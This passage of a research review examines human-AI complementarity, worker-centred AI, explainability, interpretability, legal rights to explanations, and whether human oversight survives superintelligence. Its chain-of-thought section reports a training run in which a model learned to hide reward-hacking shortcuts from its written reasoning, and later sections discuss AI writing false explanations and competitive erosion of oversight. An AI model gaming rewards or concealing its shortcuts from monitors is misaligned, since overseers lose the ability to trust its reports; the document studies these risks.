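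In October 2026 they published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers did small checks. The update has 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern is much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because just 54 of 451 experiments had measured the AI alone. Without the outliers, that shortfall shrinks to 0.20. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the studies presumably tested models much weaker than today's, and stronger models would probably make complementarity harder.

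In the update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so both did the whole task and the person had to choose between two answers. But the link between dividing the work and better results is only a correlation, and experimenters may have divided the work mainly where the task divided easily.

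*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. In its model, the AI's advice helps the person once the AI is good enough, but above a second, higher threshold, bypassing the person gives better results. Complementarity occurs between the two thresholds. The gap between them narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's, and with enough overlap it disappears. A clerk who has met the applicant or visited the business may have something to add, while a clerk who reads the same form as the AI probably doesn't.

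### Chess, forecasting and research proposals

Chess was once the standard example of a successful partnership between people and computers. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which players use computers to help them. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the player's skill or the computer's power.

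Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrides one usually makes a worse move. In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may consult programs, and nearly all top-level games are now draws, which leaves little room to show that human help still adds strength. In the condition for reviewers, a is now so close to 1 that almost any interference is a net loss. People kept ordinary chess for themselves by banning computer help during games, which they could do because a weaker move harms nobody outside the game.

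AI has only recently caught up with people at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points per question behind. The gap shrank to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by summer, a difference far too small to show that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

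The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly repackage market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection matters for complementarity because an AI that copies market prices is copying people and will tend to share their mistakes.

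Forecasts are easier to combine than loan decisions because they are numbers, which people can average without knowing who is right. If two forecasters are equally accurate and r is the correlation between their errors, averaging their forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + r)/2. With r = 0.6, the error falls by 20 per cent. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends combining superforecasters with AI, and the arithmetic supports this when the two are equally skilled. Wilson's results compare separate teams of people and bots, so they can't show how well a mixed team would have done.

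People still seem to be better than AI at judging research proposals in AI safety. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one had clearly scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so being good at other work doesn't seem to make a model good at this.

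The test somewhat favours people because it counts agreement with researchers as correct. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. The model scores are also uncertain by about 10 points either way. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that the model had used very little computing and no web search. *TASTE* is therefore decent evidence that AI doesn't yet share these researchers' judgement, but weaker evidence that their judgement is better.

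### The economic case for complementing workers

A tool complements workers in the economic sense if it makes their work more valuable, whether or not worker and tool together outperform the tool alone. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers and companies put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that let people do new things. A machine that does the same work as a person lowers the wage the person can demand. Workers who lose bargaining power also lose political influence and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because the workers then have little power to change the arrangement.

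He illustrates the value of new abilities with a thought experiment. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pots and tunics, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the improvement in living standards since then came from doing things that nobody could do before.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made a related case in a 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, urging governments to fund research into tools that complement workers and to stop taxing wages more heavily than equipment and software. Their latest version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. It sorts new technologies into five kinds, of which only one, technology that creates new tasks for people, is clearly pro-worker.

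In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The gains went mostly to less experienced agents, while the work of the best agents got slightly worse. Acemoglu and his colleagues would be more cautious than most people about saying that the assistant complemented these workers, because a tool that lets beginners do an expert's work can also reduce what the expert's skill is worth.

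A person who is worse than the AI at everything can still do useful work. Suppose that in an hour a bank's AI can assess 60 loan applications or answer 20 customer calls, while a clerk can assess 5 or answer 10. To answer 10 calls, the AI would give up 30 assessments and the clerk only 5. As long as computing time is scarce, the bank gains by having the clerk answer calls. But it won't pay the clerk more for those 10 calls than half an hour of computing would cost. If computing gets cheap enough, the bank may keep the clerk only at a wage too low to live on.

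New tasks are a better hope, and there is historical evidence for them. Autor and other economists have estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. That happened because machines couldn't do the new jobs. If an AI learned new tasks faster than people could, it would take over those tasks too, so the case for pro-worker AI is strongest while people are still better at some important tasks. During that time, governments and companies can still influence which tools engineers build. The economic argument also gives them a reason to favour pro-worker tools that doesn't depend on accuracy, because workers who can bargain have more control over their own lives.

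### When other people pay for the human role

Keeping people in a job where they add errors harms those they serve. Suppose a hospital's AI diagnoses 95 per cent of patients correctly, and doctors who have the final say bring that down to 92 per cent. Keeping the doctors in charge then means 30 more wrong diagnoses for every 1,000 patients. Anyone who argues from autonomy has to count this harm, because patients have plans too, and untreated illness can seriously disrupt them.

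Results can be much worse when the AI is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, an extreme case of automation bias. In such cases the patient gets neither the AI's usual accuracy nor an independent human opinion.

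Wei Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, wants people and AI to make up for each other's weaknesses while people keep the final authority. On present evidence, these aims often conflict when the AI is better. A defender of human-centric AI has to choose between them or define "final authority" as something other than making the final decision in each case.

The objection has limits. Experimenters usually measure an AI's accuracy on cases like those it was built for, and it may do much worse on a new disease or after a change in the economy. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy in ordinary years might prevent a disaster in a bad one. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that law, ethics or safety sometimes rules out full automation, in which case the person and AI together should be compared with the person alone. Some patients may want a doctor to decide, and respecting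 their autonomy means letting them have one if they know how much accuracy they will lose.

None of this justifies a human veto over every routine case. Doctors could instead audit random samples, investigate complaints, take the kinds of cases they handle better and suspend the AI if its results get worse. They would still control the system but would interfere less often with its right answers. It seems fair to concede to the objection that where people can check the results and the AI is reliably better, the person at the screen should not have the last word just for the sake of having it.

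### Aims and means

People might still choose the aims even if an AI chooses the means. The bank's directors could decide how many defaults to accept in order to lend to more new businesses, while the AI estimates who will repay. A patient could choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, and leave the treatment plan to the AI. Shneiderman's automated pain pump divides the work this way.

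If this division reflects what each side is good at, AI should be better at carrying out projects than at choosing them. Consistent with this, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) points the other way. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. In these fields, the models chose much the same tasks and general methods as the scientists, but rarely the same concrete approaches. If people claim the choice of aims because they are better at it, the next generation of models might overturn that claim.

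A better reason is that the aims belong to the people who have them. *IdeaTaste* measures whether a model can predict what scientists will pursue, but even a model that predicted this perfectly would have no right to decide it for them. The loan applicant wants a delivery business. An AI might have guessed this, or might correctly judge that the applicant would earn more as an employee, but neither would entitle it to decide what the applicant does with their life. This reason is just as strong when the AI is more capable, although it applies more clearly to a person's own life than to a bank's lending policy, where many people's aims conflict.

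In practice aims and means are hard to separate, because people work out what they want partly by learning what they would have to give up for it. The directors might approve 50 more new businesses if that meant 5 more defaults, but not if it meant 20. If they rely only on the AI's estimate of defaults, an error in it changes their choice of aim. And if the AI prepares three lending policies for them to choose from, it has already made much of the decision by leaving out other policies.

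The directors can partly protect themselves. They can compare last year's estimates with the defaults that followed, even if they couldn't have made the estimates themselves, and they can ask a different supplier for policies that the AI left out. These checks take far less skill than judging each application, so people could probably keep doing them longer. They work less well when results take decades to appear, or when people discover their aims as they work, as scientists often do.

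If the directors choose the aims and the AI chooses the means, the bank's customers and staff gain little. The clerk chooses neither, and the applicant still depends on a policy that somebody else set. Applicants would share in choosing the aims only if they could go to other lenders with different policies, or if the public had a say in the criteria.

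## Do explanations give people enough understanding to stay in control?

The bank's directors can set its lending policy only if they know what the scoring system rewards, and applicants can plan around that policy only if somebody can tell them what led to a refusal. Explainability is meant to meet both needs. A system is explainable if someone can account for its outputs in terms a person can follow. The account is faithful if it describes what produced the output rather than a merely plausible cause.

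For small models that work on named facts, explanations can give people most of the understanding they need. For large networks, explanations are partial and sometimes false. In experiments, explanations have often made people trust an AI more without making them better at catching its mistakes. The exceptions are mostly explanations that point to something a person can check.

### Explaining one refusal

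Suppose the bank uses the formula

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments,

with income in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 3. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed two payments scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0, so the bank refuses the loan.

The simplest explanation is the formula itself. The clerk can see every factor that counts, see that postcode isn't one of them, and work out the result for any other applicant.

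Another kind of explanation, called attribution, compares the result with a reference case and divides the difference among the inputs. Suppose the average applicant earns £35,000 and has missed half a payment, for a score of 5.5. The refused applicant scores 5.5 points less, with 1 point due to income and 4.5 to missed payments. But compared with people who earn £50,000 and have missed three payments, and so score 1, the applicant loses 4 points for income and gains 3 for missed payments. Both attributions are correct, but the first suggests that the applicant should mainly fix missed payments, and the second suggests raising income.

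A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored 3 and got the loan. An income of £45,000 would also have been enough. The bank can explain this without publishing its formula. But the applicant can't undo a missed payment, so they also need to know how long it stays on their record.

Researchers can also study a model's internal parts. That adds nothing here, because the model contains only two multiplications and a subtraction, but for networks with billions of parameters it is a research field of its own.

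The other explanations don't work well for such a network either. The formula subtracts 3 points for a missed payment, whoever the applicant is. In a network, the effect of a missed payment can depend on every other input, so no single number describes it. Thirty yes-or-no facts about an applicant can combine in more than a billion ways, and the network could score each combination differently. A language model that takes the applicant's letters and bank statements as input may not even have a separate input for missed payments. The bank can still change one fact, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. That gives a true counterfactual for this applicant today, but it may be wrong for the next applicant, or for the same one next year if their income has changed too.

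### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making such decisions should use models people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that a separate explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, the people relying on it don't know which tenth. The claim that it must be wrong is a little too strong, since an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "Your missed payments counted against you" can be true of a refused loan applicant even if it leaves out that their income counted too.

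Rudin argues more convincingly that an explanation can predict a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. ProPublica journalists used a simple model that included race to approximate COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. They concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS might have produced the same pattern without using race directly.

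COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a learning algorithm found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant may think it unfair to count sex against them, but they can at least see that the rules do so. Short rules also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff enter each item wrongly 1 per cent of the time, a form with 130 items has a 73 per cent chance of containing an error.

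Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The readable ones let the team find and correct faults in the data, and the most accurate models it ended up with were simple.

Later work mostly supports this for data in tables, such as loan records. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies. In one, which compared models on 16 drug-research tasks, readable models were only slightly less accurate. The other looked at real policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A bank might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy to get a model its clerks can read.

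*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested a compact model that came close to its strongest rivals, but did not beat them, with 14 to 28 times fewer parts. The only rival with a statistically significant lead was also a type of model designed for people to read. A person may be able to follow each part of such a model but not hold all the parts in mind at once.

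The case for readable models is weaker for images, speech and ordinary text. *Transparent AI* (2025) warns that the gap in accuracy may be larger where a model has to pick up subtle patterns in many inputs. Readable models also take more work to build. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), matching an opaque model's accuracy requires a lot of specialist knowledge, so the trade-off may be with experts' time rather than accuracy. Companies would also struggle to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests banning opaque models for some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least making sellers report how well readable models perform. Either measure would probably help the loan applicant, but a general-purpose AI agent would still be unreadable.

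### Explanations added afterwards

When engineers have no readable model that does the job, they explain an opaque one after the fact. For images, they often use a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most affected the output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for a photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photo the network relied on, but not why those parts led it to label the photo a husky rather than a flute.

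Different attribution methods often disagree about which inputs mattered, and it is hard to tell which method is right. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proposes a simple test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, adding up the stated effects should give the model's predictions for new cases. This works perfectly for the loan formula. But if the bank forgave missed payments only for people with seasonal incomes, no fixed effect for missed payments would be right for everyone, and the explanation would partly fail the test.

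Selbæk and Hammer tried four popular explanation methods on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones, and none was always best. The ranking depended on whether the inputs were related to each other, as income and missed payments usually are. They also deliberately damaged some explanations and found that some widely used quality measures rated the damaged versions higher. A bank could therefore buy an explanation tool with excellent ratings and still give its customers bad explanations.

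These tools are still useful for finding mistakes. One network that read X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's anatomy. Rudin accepts that even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed this. An engineer can treat an explanation as a clue and test it, but the applicant usually can't test it and has to take it as the reason.

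### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the steps a network actually takes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Each of the model's internal units has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. The researchers traced which features affected which others, grouped similar ones by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by intervening in the original model.

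In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the model was not just recalling a memorised answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the explanation was faithful, because it correctly predicted the effect of changing the model. It also gave the researchers a little control. They also found that the model planned its rhymes, activating features for possible final words, including "rabbit", before it wrote the second line of a couplet.

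These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. If the bank could trace its agent's decisions equally well, it would have no satisfying account of about 750 of every 1,000 refusals, and only a partial account of the rest.

By 2026, researchers were using AI for much of the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces a computation, groups the features, and has a language model describe them and check its descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling, which had taken people a lot of time. This makes it practical to study more prompts and larger models, but it means people rely on one AI's description of another. They can still test that description by interfering with the network, as in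 the Dallas example.

Progress has been slower on the behaviour that matters most for control. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most detailed analyses still concern small models or narrow tasks. It describes a large gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in the most capable systems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They think this gap may widen as models grow, which would support step 2 of the autonomy argument. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. An engineer who finds and removes the features for postcodes may conclude that the bank's model no longer uses postcodes, when it has another way of working them out.

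Even a complete trace would help the supplier and the regulator more than the applicant. The supplier and the regulator could check whether the system relied on postcodes, but the applicant would need someone to reduce millions of features to one or two facts that would have changed the result.

### Can a model explain itself?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without training. But the written reasoning may not describe the computation behind the answer, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text.

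Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match what happened inside the network. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn to do. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their decisions, but someone relying on the model would still be wrong to treat its account as a record of how it reached the answer.

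Reasoning that a model writes before answering can be better evidence, because the model may need it to reach the answer. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a Google DeepMind finding that written reasoning is more faithful when the task can't be done without it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading a model's reasoning could expose cheating on coding tasks far better than watching only its actions and outputs.

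Training can weaken this advantage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often throughout.

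Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number the model did not mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The bank's supplier could easily do the same thing on purpose. If regulators objected to reasoning that mentioned postcodes, the supplier might train the model to stop mentioning them, and the model might still use them. Written reasoning is useful evidence only while nobody trains it to look acceptable. Even then it can be incomplete, since the reasoning left out more than a tenth of the shortcuts at the start of Google's run.

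### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

A faithful explanation doesn't help if people can't use it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results beyond what showing the AI's confidence did. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

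Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected people weren't thinking about the explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, they asked participants to replace ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who got a recommendation with an explanation right away, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

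Buijsman and colleagues reviewed further experiments and report that explanations did not help people reject wrong outputs more often, accept right ones more often, or predict what a system would do with new inputs. This is partly why they recommend failure signals instead, though they accept that better explanations may be possible in future. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

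Language models give much more fluent explanations, which may make the problem worse. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

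Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose the bank's AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right. Without explanations, a clerk accepts 80 of the 90 right decisions and corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, for 85 correct results. With explanations, the clerk accepts 88 of the right ones but corrects only 2 of the wrong ones, for 90. The explanations improve the results, but only to what the AI would achieve without a clerk, and the clerk now catches fewer than half as many errors. The explanations have therefore failed if their purpose was to help people control the AI.

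Explanations seem to improve people's judgement when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. When a maze was hard and the explanation highlighted the AI's route, people could follow the line and see whether it went through a wall, so they accepted fewer wrong answers. The results with sources and contradictions also fit this pattern, because people can look up a source or notice a contradiction.

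The bank clerk can't check an explanation like "income contributed −1 point." But if the explanation is "You missed payments in March and April," the applicant can use bank statements to show that the April payment arrived on time. People don't need to understand the whole model to do this, but the explanation has to include a fact they can verify. Even then, checking that fact won't reveal an error in how the system weighs correct facts.

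The applicant also needs a way to act on what they learn, because the bank could explain a refusal perfectly and still refuse to correct it. In *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) found that most research on explanation gives people a passive role. They receive reasons and can sometimes object, but only a handful of studies let them change how the system works.

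### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives the applicant some means of doing so. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions needed to enter into a contract, but in these cases the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a bank can't avoid the rule by having a clerk pass on the score.

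Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Rudin complained that it wasn't clear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The court partly answered this in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor.

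The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A description of every step wouldn't be enough, and neither would a complicated formula, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. But telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, and that is very close to a counterfactual. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

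This is a good standard for autonomy because it concerns what the person can use and also requires faithfulness. But a single counterfactual may leave out an easier way to get the loan, and the bank may choose the one most convenient for itself. Applicants also usually get the explanation after they are refused, but Vaassen argues that people often need to know before they apply which factors will count.

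Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can also ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a clerk who really used their own judgement after seeing the score. This partly addresses Vaassen's criticism that the draft Act focused on those who use AI systems at the expense of the people affected.

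Neither law requires the bank to choose a model it can explain well. A bank with an opaque system may have to work out the main reasons for a decision afterwards, using methods that can disagree with each other. If the bank gets those reasons wrong, the applicant is unlikely to notice. Rudin's proposed rule would address this problem before the bank bought the system.

### Is tested reliability enough?

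Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is a mistake, at least in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Evidence that it worked justified its use. Insisting on explanations could harm patients if the explainable system were less accurate.

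In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) explain how people can be justified in trusting a system they can't see into. Engineers can verify and validate it, test whether small changes disrupt it, examine its record of successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge of the problem. Durán and Jongsma add that having good reason to believe an output doesn't settle whether a doctor should act on it.

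This is a strong reply to anyone who wants explanations mainly for accuracy, especially since the experiments give little reason to think explanations help people catch errors. A hospital would usually learn more from testing the system on thousands of cases than from reading its account of each one. But the tests only show that the system is reliable for cases like those tested, and a doctor can't tell from a good average whether a particular patient is an exception. In lending, the tests are weak because the bank never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

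Aspirin also poses little problem for autonomy because, even without knowing the mechanism, the patient knows what the drug is likely to do, wants that effect and can decline to take it. The loan applicant, by contrast, didn't choose the scoring system, and it serves the bank's aims. Proof that it predicts defaults very accurately would give the bank a good reason to use it, but wouldn't help the applicant decide what to do next year. Vaassen's imaginary system for government jobs, GOV-1, left candidates unable to plan even though it was extremely reliable.

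Even a patient who is happy to rely on an opaque system needs to know what it is reliable at. Suppose it recommends an operation that adds two years of life on average but leaves many people in pain. Tests may show that it predicts survival very well, but they can't show whether two more years are worth the pain to this patient. A system that gives only its recommendation makes that judgment for the patient. Patients can make it themselves if they are given the likely survival and pain with and without the operation, and nobody has to explain how the network arrived at those figures.

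## Would human-centric AI still work with superintelligence?

Doctors can check an AI system's figures for survival and pain against what happened to earlier patients. A superintelligence would understand the disease better than the doctors, and might predict the patient's regrets better than the patient could. The usual form of human-centric AI, in which a person reviews a machine's proposals, would probably stop working with such a system. People might still set the aims and keep the power to refuse. That would depend less on the design of any one system than on laws, who controls the computers, and whether people can get trustworthy help from other AI systems.

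### When the machine is better at everything

The bank gained by passing applicants with seasonal incomes to the clerk because the clerk judged them better than the AI did. Suppose a new system gets 99.9 per cent of every kind of case right and can identify when the clerk would do better. It would hardly ever pass a case to the clerk. A clerk who reviewed its decisions would probably add more errors than they removed, and the machine in the off-switch game would have almost no reason to wait for such a person.

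Other safeguards would weaken too. The hospital could test its radiologists with old scans because it knew the answers, but nobody could plant an error that only a superintelligence would make. The clerk could still preview the agent's 40 steps, but not their effect on the bank in ten years. Explanations might help, since a superintelligence could be an excellent teacher, and four grandmasters did learn something from AlphaZero's moves. But a superintelligence could also be excellent at writing false explanations that people believe, and explanations give people no more control if they can't tell the true ones from the false ones.

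No current system is this good at everything. Models still seem worse than researchers at picking promising research proposals, for example.

### The price of waiting for a person

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and people spend 5 of them approving the machine's work. A company that skips the approvals saves 5 per cent of the time. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its 95 hours shrink to 57 minutes, but the approvals still take 5 hours. A company that skips them now finishes more than six times as fast as one that keeps them, so keeping them is a much larger competitive disadvantage than before.

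This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, uses the law to argue that self-improving AI won't explode in capability soon, since training takes months and data centres take years to build. That is a fair point about steps no company can skip, but companies can skip human approval. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls thorough human review a final backstop when AI systems do AI research, but adds that it slows the work by "capping machine speed at human speed".

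Suppose two banks compete. One has clerks approve each loan and answers in two days, while the other skips that step and answers in a minute. If the faster bank's decisions are as good, applicants will go there, and the slower bank will have to drop its clerks or lose its customers, even though both boards might have preferred that every bank keep its clerks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure across the economy, and they expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that don't.

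A regulator could stop this race inside one country by requiring the same approvals of every bank, but countries also compete with each other. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement on automated AI research whose backers include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". AI companies have an interest in saying this because it excuses them from slowing down alone, but the two banks would face the same pressure.

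### How much people still steer

AI companies are a good place to check whether human roles are disappearing, because they compete hard and have the best tools. Huxiu reported that by September 2026, AI was making 91.3 per cent of the code changes inside Google DeepMind. But only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, meaning a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote core parts. Google concluded in its October safety report that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end.

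*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress. This is hard to reconcile fully with the October finding. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself and said that people would continue to oversee it.

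The 88 per cent figure is good evidence that people still do a lot of steering, but it measures how often they gave instructions, not how much those instructions mattered, so an engineer who typed "try again" three times would count. The share could also fall quickly. If AI produced ten times as many changes and people could steer only as many as they do now, it would drop to about 9 per cent, even if nobody had decided to give people a smaller role.

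*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes disagreement among experts about where automated AI research will lead. Some expect full automation, with rapid gains in capability and less human understanding and control, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The DeepMind figures fit both views, because companies have good reason to keep people involved as long as people still improve the results.

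### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from jobs to whole societies. In their account, people could permanently lose their influence even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
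3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying for weaker laws.
6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive.

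The most original part is the claim in step 2 about the influence people have without trying. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers' spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore have to make things that people want. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states living on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, the same might happen in other states.

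The obvious remedies may shift the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could buy what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

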